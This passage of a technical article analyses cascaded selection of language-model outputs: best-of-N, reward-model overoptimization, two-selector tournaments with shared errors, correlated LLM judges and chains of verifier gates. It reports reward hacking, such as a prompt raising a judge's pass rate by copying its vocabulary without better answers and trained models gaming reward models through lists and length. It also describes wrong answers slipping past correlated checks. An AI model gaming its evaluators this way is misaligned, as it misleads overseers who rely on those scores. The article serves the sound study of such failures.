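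A single best-of-N selection would need about 12 million complete answers to reach 15.3 nats. The step-by-step system generates about as much text as four complete answers, and choosing once among four complete answers gives 0.64 nats. By this measure, the same amount of text allows 24 times as much selection when the system selects during generation.

### Why the total cannot go into the one-selector law

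Using the square root of a chain's divergence as d in the best-of-N law isn't a valid way to predict the chain's gain, even when the divergence is correct. For the 24 small selections, d would be the square root of 15.3, or 3.9. With the previous section's example values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the calculation gives a gain of 0.09, compared with a peak of 1.0, which would mean that the selections waste nearly all of the possible improvement.

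Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each selector, using candidates drawn from one unchanged model. A second selector has its own coefficients and chooses from a pool that the first has changed. Even when a single scorer is used throughout, scoring partial answers at each step is a different task from the one those coefficients describe.

The more basic problem is that divergence measures how far the outputs moved but not in which direction. Suppose the second stage of the 16-by-16 tournament picks whichever group winner comes last in alphabetical order. If alphabetical order has nothing to do with quality, the second stage leaves average quality unchanged but doubles the divergence from 1.84 to 3.67 nats. With the same α and β, the law would predict a rise in gain from 0.90 to 1.00. Gao and colleagues warn more generally that some changes to a model increase the divergence without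 raising either the selector's score or the gold score, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially.

Wahi constructs an example in which the distribution farther from the starting distribution has a smaller average overestimate. The starting distribution gives equal probability to three equally good answers, and the selector wrongly gives the second an extra point. A distribution that puts 70% on the first answer and 15% on each of the others is 0.28 nats from the starting distribution, and its average overestimate is 0.15 points. Another distribution puts 40% on the second answer and is 0.013 nats from the starting distribution, but its average overestimate is 0.40 points.

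Divergence still gives a limit on the damage. If a selector's errors all lie within a range of width M, Wahi shows that the average error can change by at most M√(KL/2). The average can't change by more than M anyway, so this limit is informative only below 2 nats, where it is smaller than M. A single selection reaches 2 nats at about N = 19. The 16-by-16 tournament with independent or matching selectors and the 24-step search are both well above 2 nats, so the limit is uninformative for these cascades.

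Many systems also change the model's instructions before selecting among its answers, and Wahi treats this change as a separate stage. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of answers that passed a judge's check of their reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The gain came from adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the answers identified defects no more precisely than before.

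If the system then applies best-of-N, the usual bound on KL divergence holds relative to the model with the new prompt, but not the old one. Adding the divergence from the prompt change to the divergence from selection does not give a valid bound either, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

The total divergence from the original model can be much larger than the sum of the divergences at each stage. Suppose a flawed kind of answer gets the top score, and a new prompt raises its probability from one in a million to one in a hundred without changing the relative probabilities of other answers. The prompt's divergence is only 0.08 nats. Best-of-256 then returns the flawed answer 92% of the time, compared with about once in 4,000 attempts without the new prompt. If all other answers tie, this selection adds 3.99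 nats, so the two stages sum to 4.07 nats, but the actual divergence from the original model is 12.5 nats.

### Selecting from a model already trained on a score

Reinforcement learning can also be the first stage of a chain, with best-of-N choosing among the trained model's outputs. If both stages use the same selector, the chain rule implies that the total divergence from the untrained model is greater than the sum of the divergences each stage would produce alone. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and training raises all of them by two standard deviations without changing their spread, which is a divergence of 2 nats. Best-of-16 alone produces 1.84 nats, but the two stages together produce 7.4 nats, about as much as best-of-4,300 from the untrained model. This calculation leaves out the fact that real training usually makes outputs less varied as well.

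*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of combining reinforcement learning with best-of-N selection, using a model that answers questions by browsing the web. The starting model had 175 billion parameters and had learned the task only from human demonstrations. People preferred its best-of-64 answers to its ordinary ones 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning against the same reward model, they preferred the new answers to the starting model's ordinary ones only 58% of the time. Using both methods did little better than best-of-N alone.

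Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons. Both stages optimize the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, especially with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes the outputs less varied, so best-of-N has less to choose from. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

More recent experiments isolate the loss of variety by using the true measure of quality as the selector, so that selection makes no errors. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with reinforcement learning, using the share of tests passed as the reward. On a set of programming contest problems, the chance that a single program was correct rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 was correct fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The trained model had become more confident and less varied, and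 some correct programs that it used to produce rarely had probably almost disappeared from its output.

Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, found the same reversal in image generation. They tested four reinforcement learning methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image model, using prompts that asked for combinations of objects. Every trained model beat the original model at N = 1, but all had fallen behind it by N = 64. The table shows the average score of the best image from the original model, a published model trained with Flow-GRPO (one of the four methods), and a model trained with QUPO, a method Wang and Ying propose.

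| Model | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.235 | 0.507 | 0.666 |
| QUPO | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0.700 |

Wang and Ying explain the reversal by comparing the two models' scores percentile by percentile. Training had lowered the top percentiles, which matter when N is large. On the most complex prompts, training barely changed the average score of a single image but made the best of 128 worse. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) describes the same mismatch in language models, where training raises the average score but best-of-N depends on the upper tail.

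The score and the quality are the same thing in these tests, so this loss isn't overoptimization. A chain of training and selection can therefore do worse than selection alone even when the selector makes no errors. The effect also depends on the task. When Wang and Ying tested how well models render text in images, the advantage of training shrank as N grew but stayed positive. On a score meant to predict human preferences, it hardly shrank.

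Training can account for the later selection. QUPO rewards each image for how much it improves the expected best of k images, over a range of k. The table shows that the model trained this way outperformed the original up to N = 128. Bagirov and colleagues use a similar objective for code. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a model trained for best-of-N learns to mix its best responses with more diverse ones.

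Results with imperfect selectors are more mixed than the WebGPT experiment suggests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that best-of-N is easy to add to a model trained on a reward model, but that doing so can worsen the exploitation of a flawed reward model's errors. However, *TRUER* (2026) reports a gain from using one learned scorer in both stages. The scorer first corrected rewards during training and then helped choose among 32 answers, where it beat majority voting in all six settings, by 0.17 to 6.67 percentage points. The rule for combining its scores came from trials on the same target sets, so these gains are probably somewhat optimistic. *TRUER* also used majority voting as its baseline, while the comparison that went badly for WebGPT was with selection on an untrained model.

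*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested a selector that differed from the training reward, again using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its Flow-GRPO version. The selector, a separate vision-language model, improved the results of both the original and the trained model when it chose among their images. Choosing the best of 16 images from the original model still gave worse results than taking a single image from the trained one. The gap was 9.3 percentage points when two automatic judges both had to pass an image, and 5.5 and 6.5 points in two checks by people.

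Each judge made errors similar to those of one stage. The judge that detects objects, as the training reward does, rejected more of the original model's correct images than of the trained model's. The vision-language judge accepted more of the selector's mistakes, and its scores showed no gap. A judge that shares errors with one stage can therefore make that stage look better than it is.

Bhatnagar also found 20 prompts, out of 398, that the trained model solved within 128 attempts and the original model did not. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved half of them. Training had therefore made some correct images common that selection could otherwise find only in a very large pool. The opposite happened at the top percentiles in Wang and Ying's tests.

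Developers can also replace the selector between stages. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning. Each round used new preference labels on the latest outputs and a newly trained reward model. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, though most methods gained little after the third. The most reliable procedure was to train each reward model on all the labels so far and restart the language model from its original version.

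Continuing from the previous round's model worked much worse. The divergence accumulated, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When training restarted each round, with labels combined in the same way, the score improved every time. New reward models therefore helped, as Gao and colleagues had calculated they might, but they could not correct a model that had already learned to exploit the earlier ones.

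## Two selectors in sequence: when errors cancel and when they add

Errors do less damage in a tournament cascade than in repeated rounds of training, because the language model stays the same and the second selector only chooses among answers that the first one picked. The second selector may correct the first one's mistakes or repeat them, depending on how much error the two share. KL divergence doesn't distinguish these cases, so the calculation has to track the selectors' scores.

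### A normal model of the tournament

Suppose a language model writes m groups of n answers to one prompt. Selector A picks the answer it scores highest in each group, and selector B picks the answer it scores highest among the m group winners. Each answer has a true quality, a score from A and a score from B. All three are measured in standard deviations from their averages and are jointly normal.

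Selector A's score has correlation ρA with true quality, selector B's score has correlation ρB, and the two scores have correlation r with each other. If the selectors' errors are independent, the scores correlate only because both track quality, and r = ρA × ρB. A larger r means that their errors are positively correlated.

Let e(n) and v be the mean and variance of the highest of n standard normal draws (e(n) is written m(N) in the section on one selector). For n = 16, e(n) is 1.77 and v is 0.295. The group winners' average quality is ρA × e(n). Their A scores are high and close together, with a variance of 0.295, down from 1 before selection.

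B's score is r times A's score plus a part independent of A's score, so this narrowing reduces the variance of B's scores among the group winners from 1 to 1 − r²(1−v). It also reduces the covariance between B's score and true quality from ρB to ρB − ρA·r·(1−v), because some of that covariance came from differences in A's score that A's selection has mostly removed.

B's favourite scores about e(m) standard deviations above the average group winner. Expected quality rises with B's score at a rate equal to the covariance divided by the variance. The average quality of the final choice is then

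gain ≈ ρA·e(n) + e(m)·[ρB − ρA·r·(1−v)] / √(1 − r²(1−v)).

The first term is A's contribution and the second is B's. This formula was derived for this comparison; it is not a published law, and nobody has fitted it to data. It treats the group winners' scores as normal, but the highest of several draws has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so the formula's results are slightly low. The error is largest when r is near 1. If both stages use the same score, with ρA = 0.7 and 16 groups of 16, the formula gives 1.91, while the exact answer is 1.98. The results below are corrected for this skew unless they are attributed to the formula.

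### Where the errors go

An answer's A score is its quality plus A's error, so among answers with the same A score, the better ones have lower A errors. The group winners have nearly the same A score. When B favours the better answers among them, it therefore also favours those that A overrated least. This removes part of the error from A's selection, but B's selection adds an overestimate of its own.

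If the two selectors share an error, however, the cascade selects for it twice. An answer that both selectors score too highly has an advantage in its group and again in the final.

The table covers 16 groups of 16 answers and two equally good selectors, with ρA = ρB = 0.7. With these values, each selector's errors vary about as much as true quality. The table compares independent errors (r = 0.49) with heavily shared ones (r = 0.9, where the errors themselves have a correlation of 0.8). All values are in standard deviations of true quality.

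| Answers | True quality | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group winners, independent errors | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Final choice, independent errors | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Group winners, shared errors | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Final choice, shared errors | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| A alone, best of all 256 | 2.0 | 2.1 | not used |

When the errors are independent, the second stage cuts A's overestimate by more than a third. B overrates the final choice by 1.4, less than the 2.1 by which A would overrate its best of 256 if used alone. When the errors are shared, the second stage increases both overestimates, and the final choice is no better than one made with A alone.

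The difference in true quality is small, about 0.15 standard deviations. Even heavily shared error doesn't make the cascade worse than an equally strict selection by A alone, as long as B is as good as A and everything is normally distributed. Shared error mainly means that the second selector adds little and the score is more inflated.

In the worst case, the errors of the two stages add up. *VERSE* (2026) describes a system that improves the software around a language model by proposing new versions and selecting among them in two stages. In each round it keeps the version with the lowest error on training tasks, and at the end it picks the saved version with the lowest error on validation tasks. If every training measurement is within a of the truth, the first stage can lose at most 2a, because it may underrate the best version by a and overrate the chosen one by a. A validation stage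 accurate to within b can lose another 2b, so the whole procedure loses at most 2a + 2b. Outside the worst case, the errors add up only if the final choice is unlucky at both stages, which is less likely when the errors are independent.

### When the second selector does harm

In the formula, B's contribution is negative when

ρB < ρA·r·(1−v).

In that case, picking a group winner at random would be better than letting B choose. This can happen even though B's scores rise with true quality.

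Suppose ρA = 0.8, ρB = 0.3 and r = 0.6, again with 16 groups of 16. Then ρB is below the threshold of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.705, or 0.34. The group winners have an average quality of 1.41. After B chooses among them, the average is 1.33 by the formula, or about 1.37 with the correction for skew. B's selection was meant to raise quality but slightly lowers it.

This can happen, for example, if B mostly measures length, which A also overrates. Longer answers are slightly better on average, so B's scores correlate positively with quality. But when A gives two answers the same score, B picks the longer one, which is probably worse because more of its score from A comes from its length. If B were just as weak but its errors were independent of A's, r would be only 0.24, and B would raise the average from 1.41 to about 1.7.

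If the errors are independent, B cannot do this kind of harm as long as its correlation with quality is positive. The condition for harm becomes ρB < ρA²·ρB·(1−v), which is impossible because ρA² and 1−v are both below 1. Harm requires shared error and a second selector that is clearly worse than the first. It becomes more likely as the first stage gets stricter. With groups of 1,000, v falls to about 0.12, and the threshold in the example rises from 0.34 to 0.42.

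A random choice among the group winners is a weak baseline, however, because the developer could also have let A choose among all 256 answers, which gives 2.26 when ρA = 0.8. A B with independent errors needs a ρB of about 0.74 to match that. Independent errors can therefore make up for B being slightly less accurate than A, but not for it being much less accurate.

The order of the selectors also matters. Swapping them in the harmful example, so that B picks the group winners and A makes the final choice, raises average quality from about 1.37 to 1.9. When the number of groups equals their size and r is positive, the formula always gives higher average quality with the better selector last. The second selector loses ρ·r·(1−v) of its covariance with quality, where ρ is the first selector's correlation with quality, so the loss is smaller when the first selector is weaker. This order usually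 takes less compute as well, since the better selector is likely to need more compute per answer and has to score only 16 answers instead of 256.

### Rare, extreme errors

The normal model has no answers with enormous errors, and real data may not fit it. In tests of rewritten instructions, Hu and Tang compared two predictions of how much of a winner's measured lead was real. A normal model missed the observed share by 0.064 on average, and a model using the actual distribution of effects missed by 0.034. The normal model made selection look too reliable where the true effects were heavy-tailed.

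Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can make the winners of very large groups no better than random answers (see the section on one selector). But if A has such errors and B's errors are normal and independent of A's, B can still select for quality from what is in effect a random sample. With 16 groups and ρB = 0.7, the expected quality of B's choice is 1.24. The second stage adds far more here than in the normal case because the first stage has failed to improve on random choice.

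The same thing happens with a rare defect at realistic pool sizes. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that makes A score it above everything else, and that flawed answers are otherwise of ordinary quality. Choosing alone from 256 answers, A returns a flawed one 23% of the time, because that is how often the pool contains one. In a tournament with 16 groups of 16, about 1.6% of A's group winners are flawed. If B doesn't have A's weakness, it will usually score the other winners higher, so the final choice is flawed less than 1.6% of the time. With B first and A second, A chooses from only 16 answers, and the final choice is flawed about 1.6% of the time. If both selectors have the same weakness, the final choice is flawed 23% of the time, as with A alone.

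This difference is much larger than the one between the two normal examples, and r may not reveal it. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand would barely change a correlation computed on a few hundred ordinary answers.

A partial overlap can also be enough. If B's score contains a tenth of A's heavy-tailed error, that tenth is also heavy-tailed, and with large enough groups it will dominate B's choice too. The effect grows much more slowly when errors are normally distributed. *The random analyst* (2026) studies a search that selects on one score and reports another quantity, whose error is correlated with the score. If the correlation is 0.1, the average error of the reported result is 0.18 standard deviations for the best of 16 candidates and 0.49 for the best of a million. The paper shows that a large enough search can amplify even a correlation that shrinks towards zero.

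*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) describes a related effect in accept-or-reject gates, where the errors that reach the late gates are those most likely to pass the early ones.

### How much error real selectors share

The usual way to get a second selector is to train another reward model or call another company's model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the first thorough test of how much reward models differ from each other. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. The team then trained each model further, a step called fine-tuning, to produce five reward models, each with a different fine-tuning seed.

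The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which answer was best. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretrained model and 26% of the time if they did not.

The scores the reward models gave to each other's winners are more useful here. With the largest models, best-of-64 raised the selecting model's own score by 2.21 points over a random summary. For the same winners, the gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretrained model and 1.68 points when scored by those from different pretrained models. These gains are 89% and 76% of the selecting model's own gain, and in the normal model these shares estimate r. The shares were nearly identical for best-of-2 (90% and 76%), as the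 normal model predicts, so it describes these scores reasonably well between best-of-2 and best-of-64.

An r of 0.76 isn't enough to tell how much of the agreement is shared error, because the reward models may also agree when both judge an answer correctly. If both had a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, the 16-by-16 tournament would reach about 2.02 with different pretrained models and 1.99 with a shared one. Changing the pretraining seed would help a little, but far less than making the errors fully independent would. All the reward models for a task also learned from the same preference data, whatever their pretraining seed.

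Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against their reward models with reinforcement learning and found several flaws that all the reward models shared. A model trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was general quality, and lost their numbers when it was factual consistency. Combining the scores of five reward models with different pretraining seeds did not prevent any of this. A second selector from the same collection would therefore have given high scores to the same flawed outputs as the first.

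Shortly before, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their five reward models shared a pretrained model and all their training data, and differed only in fine-tuning seed. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs the team deliberately reversed a quarter of them. Ranking answers by the lowest of their five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 answers to choose from. Ranking by the average alone did lead to overoptimization in the runs with reversed labels.

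The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared flaws under reinforcement learning, which moves outputs much further from the initial policy than best-of-N does. Coste and colleagues also needed a KL penalty to eliminate overoptimization in that setting. Their best-of-N result shows that some harmful errors differ even between reward models that have nearly everything in common. But comparing reward models may reveal a small model's errors relative to a gold model more easily than it reveals errors relative to human judgment that many models share.

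Language models that act as judges share a good deal of error even when different companies make them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For k judges with average error correlation c, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

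k / (1 + (k−1)c),

which comes to 2.2 for the nine judges. However many judges of this kind a developer adds, the number cannot exceed 1/c, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. The panel did worse than independent voting would have, and shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee independent errors. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

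The number of effective votes describes panels, which count all votes at once. In a cascade, the correlation between a particular pair of judges matters more, and it varies widely. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for judges choosing the better of two answers. Their results are below, along with Kohli's on similar data.

| Judges | Average error correlation |
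|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.44 |
| Two trained Qwen judges that differ only in random seed (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 |
| One frontier model and one small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 |

The three frontier judges in the top row were right about 92% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for the difficulty of each pair of answers left the correlation between their errors almost unchanged. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the same judges were right only 71% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so a second frontier judge would have corrected little.

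The most independent partner for a frontier judge is thus a small open-weight model, but such models were right only 66% of the time. According to the normal model, a judge like this is useful in the first stage but a poor choice for the last. Small models are usually put first anyway, because they are cheap to run.

These error correlations do not estimate r, which describes whole scores. They come from right-or-wrong marks, and reducing scores to such marks tends to hide some of the shared error. Differences between questions can instead inflate the apparent overlap, much as they inflated the apparent accuracy of Landesberg's judge. Judging two answers to the same prompt is closer to a cascade's task than answering Kohli's sentence questions is. The best measurement would compare the two selectors' errors across many answers to each prompt, preferably answers that the first selector had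 already chosen.

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a model produce 20 translations of each text and used a learned metric to choose one. In translations from English to Chinese, choosing by the metric COMET raised the COMET score by almost two points even where chrF, a simple measure of overlap with a reference translation, had not changed. COMET scores were also inflated relative to human ratings. Choosing by BLEURT, another learned metric whose scores had a correlation of 0.75 with COMET's, inflated COMET scores too, though less.

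### Experiments with two learned selectors

There is little direct evidence on learned selectors used in sequence. Nobody appears to have run a tournament that deliberately varied how much error the selectors shared and judged the result by human ratings or another measure of true quality. CodeMonkeys, a software-repair system, showed that a first stage can help a second one, but its first stage counted passed tests instead of using a learned score.

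*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports the closest experiment, in which the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 translations of each text. The two-stage systems used one learned metric to keep the best 32 and a second to pick the winner by comparing each survivor with other candidate translations. This is a filter cascade, but the logic is similar because the first stage again leaves answers with similar scores.

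MetricX-QE and MetricX belong to one family of metrics, and CometKiwi and XCOMET belong to another. The table shows the results' scores on two measures that were not used for selection, averaged over 14 language pairs. Both measures compare a translation with a human reference, and higher scores are better.

| Filter | Final selector | YiSi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | MetricX | 81.2 | 50.3 |
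| MetricX-QE | MetricX | 81.5 | 50.7 |
| CometKiwi | MetricX | 81.9 | 51.7 |
| None | XCOMET | 81.5 | 50.4 |
| MetricX-QE | XCOMET | 81.7 | 50.7 |
| CometKiwi | XCOMET | 81.9 | 51.3 |

The first three rows fit the idea that a filter from the other family helps more. The last three do not, since XCOMET did better after CometKiwi, which is from the same family, than after MetricX-QE. CometKiwi was the better filter for either second selector. It also did better than MetricX-QE on both measures when each was the only selector, so the filter's own accuracy explains the results at least as well as shared error does.

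These two measures also measure quality poorly. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and involves no selection, scored higher than all six systems on both, with 84.3 on YiSi and 57.2 on chrF. Kovacs and colleagues therefore asked people to mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. In this evaluation, selection by a single learned metric did no better than greedy decoding, even though it had raised scores on learned metrics from the other family. For example, selection by MetricX raised the XCOMET score from 82.3 to 85.5. A second selector drawn from the learned metrics would probably have shared some of the first one's errors, even if it came from the other family.

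Two of the systems in the human evaluation had two stages. One used MetricX-QE and then MetricX, and the other used a group of metrics at each stage. The best system overall averaged the ranks from many metrics in a single step. Raters did not score any system that paired a single metric with one from the other family, so the most direct test of the normal model is missing.

Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops use the same selector repeatedly. Each round reuses the same test items, and a rewrite replaces the current version only if it scores higher. With 16 items, the measured gains of rewrites accepted in the first round were 9.1 percentage points too large on average. After 11 to 20 rounds, the final version's score was 13.6 points too high. The overestimate kept growing, but by far less than 9 points per round.

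One reason may be that a lucky score makes a version harder to replace. A challenger has to beat the current version's inflated score, so the old error reduces the challenger's measured gain. At 16 items, rewrites that replaced an already selected version looked 5.2 points better than they were, while the model for fresh test items predicted 9.7. But the same effect may also cause the loop to keep a lucky version and reject a better one.

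Drawing new test items every round gives each stage fresh errors, but this did not raise the final gain as expected, though Hu and Tang tried it in only one setting with three runs. They also tested a rule that picks a winner on half of the items and accepts it only if it beats the current version on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule did no better than accepting the top scorer. Splitting a fixed set of items makes the two stages' errors more independent but also makes each stage noisier, which may have cancelled the benefit.

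## Accept-or-reject checks in series

A gate does not rank candidates, so it can't favour one because of a lucky high score, but it can still accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Its *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that pass, and its *true-accept rate* is the share of right answers that pass. The effect of a series of gates depends on how these rates change from one gate to the next.

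### Independent gates

As the first section showed, independent gates multiply the odds that a surviving answer is right. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the general rule for one gate:

odds after = odds before × (true-accept rate / false-accept rate)

In Aksu's example, a model answers correctly 55% of the time. Each gate passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so each gate quadruples the odds that a surviving answer is right. Reliability here means the share of surviving answers that are right.

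| Gates | Odds | Reliability | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 55% | 100% |
| 1 | 4.89 | 83.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 19.6 | 95.1% | 64% |
| 3 | 78.2 | 98.7% | 51% |
| 5 | 1,252 | 99.92% | 33% |

Five gates bring the failure rate below one in a thousand but reject two thirds of the right answers. A system that keeps generating until an answer passes would need between five and six attempts on average. Aksu estimates that this would take only a few dozen model calls in total, compared with about 1,400 for an equally reliable majority vote on a question with two possible answers.

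A check that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the share of right answers unchanged. Aksu also proves that no series of checks on the same evidence can beat the best single decision based on that evidence.

### Wrong answers that keep passing

Most verifiers will catch a slip in arithmetic, but many will overlook a subtle gap in an argument. Han models this difference by giving each wrong answer its own false-accept rate. Each gate then independently accepts a given wrong answer at that answer's rate.

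Suppose there are 100 wrong answers. Half are easy to catch and pass each gate with probability 10%, and half are hard to catch and pass with probability 50%, so the average false-accept rate is 30%. The first gate leaves 5 easy cases and 25 hard ones. The average false-accept rate among these 30 is 43%, because most of them are hard cases. The second gate leaves 13 wrong answers, where a constant rate of 30% would have left 9. After five gates, about 1.6 remain instead of 0.24, and nearly all of them are hard cases.

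In general, a wrong answer with false-accept rate f passes k gates with probability f^k. The average of f^k over all wrong answers is the k-th moment of f, written m_k. If right answers always pass, the gates divide the odds of a wrong answer by 1/m_k, which gives

log-odds after k gates = log-odds before − ln m_k.

This formula is exact for any distribution of f. If f is the same for every wrong answer, it reduces to the Odds Law. Otherwise, each gate adds less to the log-odds than the one before, so the Odds Law gives the correct gain for the first gate but overestimates the gain from later ones.

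In Han's main example, half of the answers are right to begin with, and f follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes depending on two parameters, a and b. The correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer is 1/(a + b + 1). An average false-accept rate of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 give a = 0.7 and b = 1.63. The false-accept rates at later gates follow from the same formula.

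| Gate | False-accept rate at this gate | Reliability if gates are independent | Reliability in Han's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

A developer who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 20 at five gates and about 3,000 at ten.

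With independent gates, the failure rate falls by a constant factor with each gate. In Han's model, the failure rate after k gates eventually falls only in proportion to k^(−b), so in this example doubling the number of gates cuts failures to about a third. Bringing the failure rate below one in a thousand would take six independent gates, compared with about 65 correlated ones.

### The blind-spot ceiling

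In that example, reliability still approaches 100%, however slowly. It can't reach 100% if some wrong answers pass every gate. If these make up a share w of all wrong answers, m_k never falls below w, and the log-odds can rise by at most −ln w. With w at 10%, no number of gates can improve the odds more than tenfold, so a system that starts at 50% reliability levels off at 91% or lower. Catching the other wrong answers more efficiently gets the system to its ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it.

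The ceiling applies only to gates that share the blind spot, so Han recommends changing the kind of verifier or the evidence it uses rather than adding more of the same gates. For example, a program that checks a formal proof has different weaknesses from a language model reading the proof. Switching to another company's language model may help less, because Kohli found that such judges' errors are strongly correlated.

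### When the right answers run out first

Real gates also reject right answers, and some right answers are harder to recognize than others. If the true-accept rate varies too, the log-odds rise by the logarithm of that rate's k-th moment minus ln m_k. Han's two-sided example keeps the same wrong answers and draws the pass rates of right answers from a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4, which has a mean of 67%. The table shows how many of 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers remain.

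| Gates | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Reliability | Reliability if gates are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 462 | 153 | 75.1% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75.1% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62.3% | nearly 100% |

Reliability peaks at five gates because the wrong answers that remain after that pass slightly more easily than the right ones. The sixth gate accepts 77.7% of the wrong answers that reach it and 76.5% of the right ones. Reliability keeps falling with each further gate, so an answer that has passed twenty gates is less likely to be right than one that has passed five. This is overoptimization, even though the gates never rank answers.

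On average, these gates are 2.2 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, which guarantees only that the first gate helps. In a long series, the outcome depends on whether nearly undetectable errors are more common than right answers that almost every gate accepts. Few developers would build a series of twenty gates, since it loses 99% of the right answers, but adding gates helps little even before reliability peaks. Going from three gates to five raises reliability by only 1.1 percentage points and cuts the surviving right answers from 330 to 181.

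If a system generates new answers until one passes, and each attempt comes from the same mix of answers, the one that passes is still a random draw from the answers that can pass. With twenty of these gates, it is right 62% of the time however long the system keeps trying. Han suggests that retrying avoids the two-sided problem because rejecting right answers then only adds time, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

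### Testing the assumptions

The theory's main simplification is to use one number per answer to represent everything the gates have in common. This suits repeated runs of one verifier, or several verifiers with the same weaknesses. Verifiers of different kinds would need a separate rate for each kind, since one may miss an error that another easily catches. Han acknowledges that following his advice would create this situation, and leaves the fuller theory for later work.

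The average false-accept rate and the correlation also don't determine what happens in a long series. Two other distributions have the same average and correlation as the beta distribution in the example. In one, half of the wrong answers pass each gate 5% of the time and the other half pass 55% of the time. In the other, 11% of wrong answers always pass and the rest pass each gate 21% of the time. All three distributions give a failure rate of 13.3% after two gates. After ten, the failure rate is 0.13% for the distribution with two equal halves, 1.8% for the beta distribution and 10% for the one in which some wrong answers always pass. A positive correlation is a good reason to distrust the Odds Law, but it isn't enough to predict the reliability of ten gates.

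Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. A model fitted to eight verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated wrong answers gave a reliability of 95.4% at five gates, compared with a true value of 95.3%. Since the simulated rates came from a beta distribution, the close match shows that the fitting procedure works but gives no evidence that real verifiers behave this way.

Measuring the correlation in a real system would be fairly easy. The developer collects wrong answers on questions with known solutions and runs the verifier twice on each. If 30% of verdicts are acceptances and 15.3% of the answers pass both times, the correlation is

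(0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3.

The wrong answers have to come from the model the system will use, because another model's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per answer gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave an almost exact one. Running the verifier R times on each answer also measures the first R moments directly, so it gives the false-accept rate for up to R gates without assuming a beta distribution. For the two-sided case, the developer would do the same with right answers.

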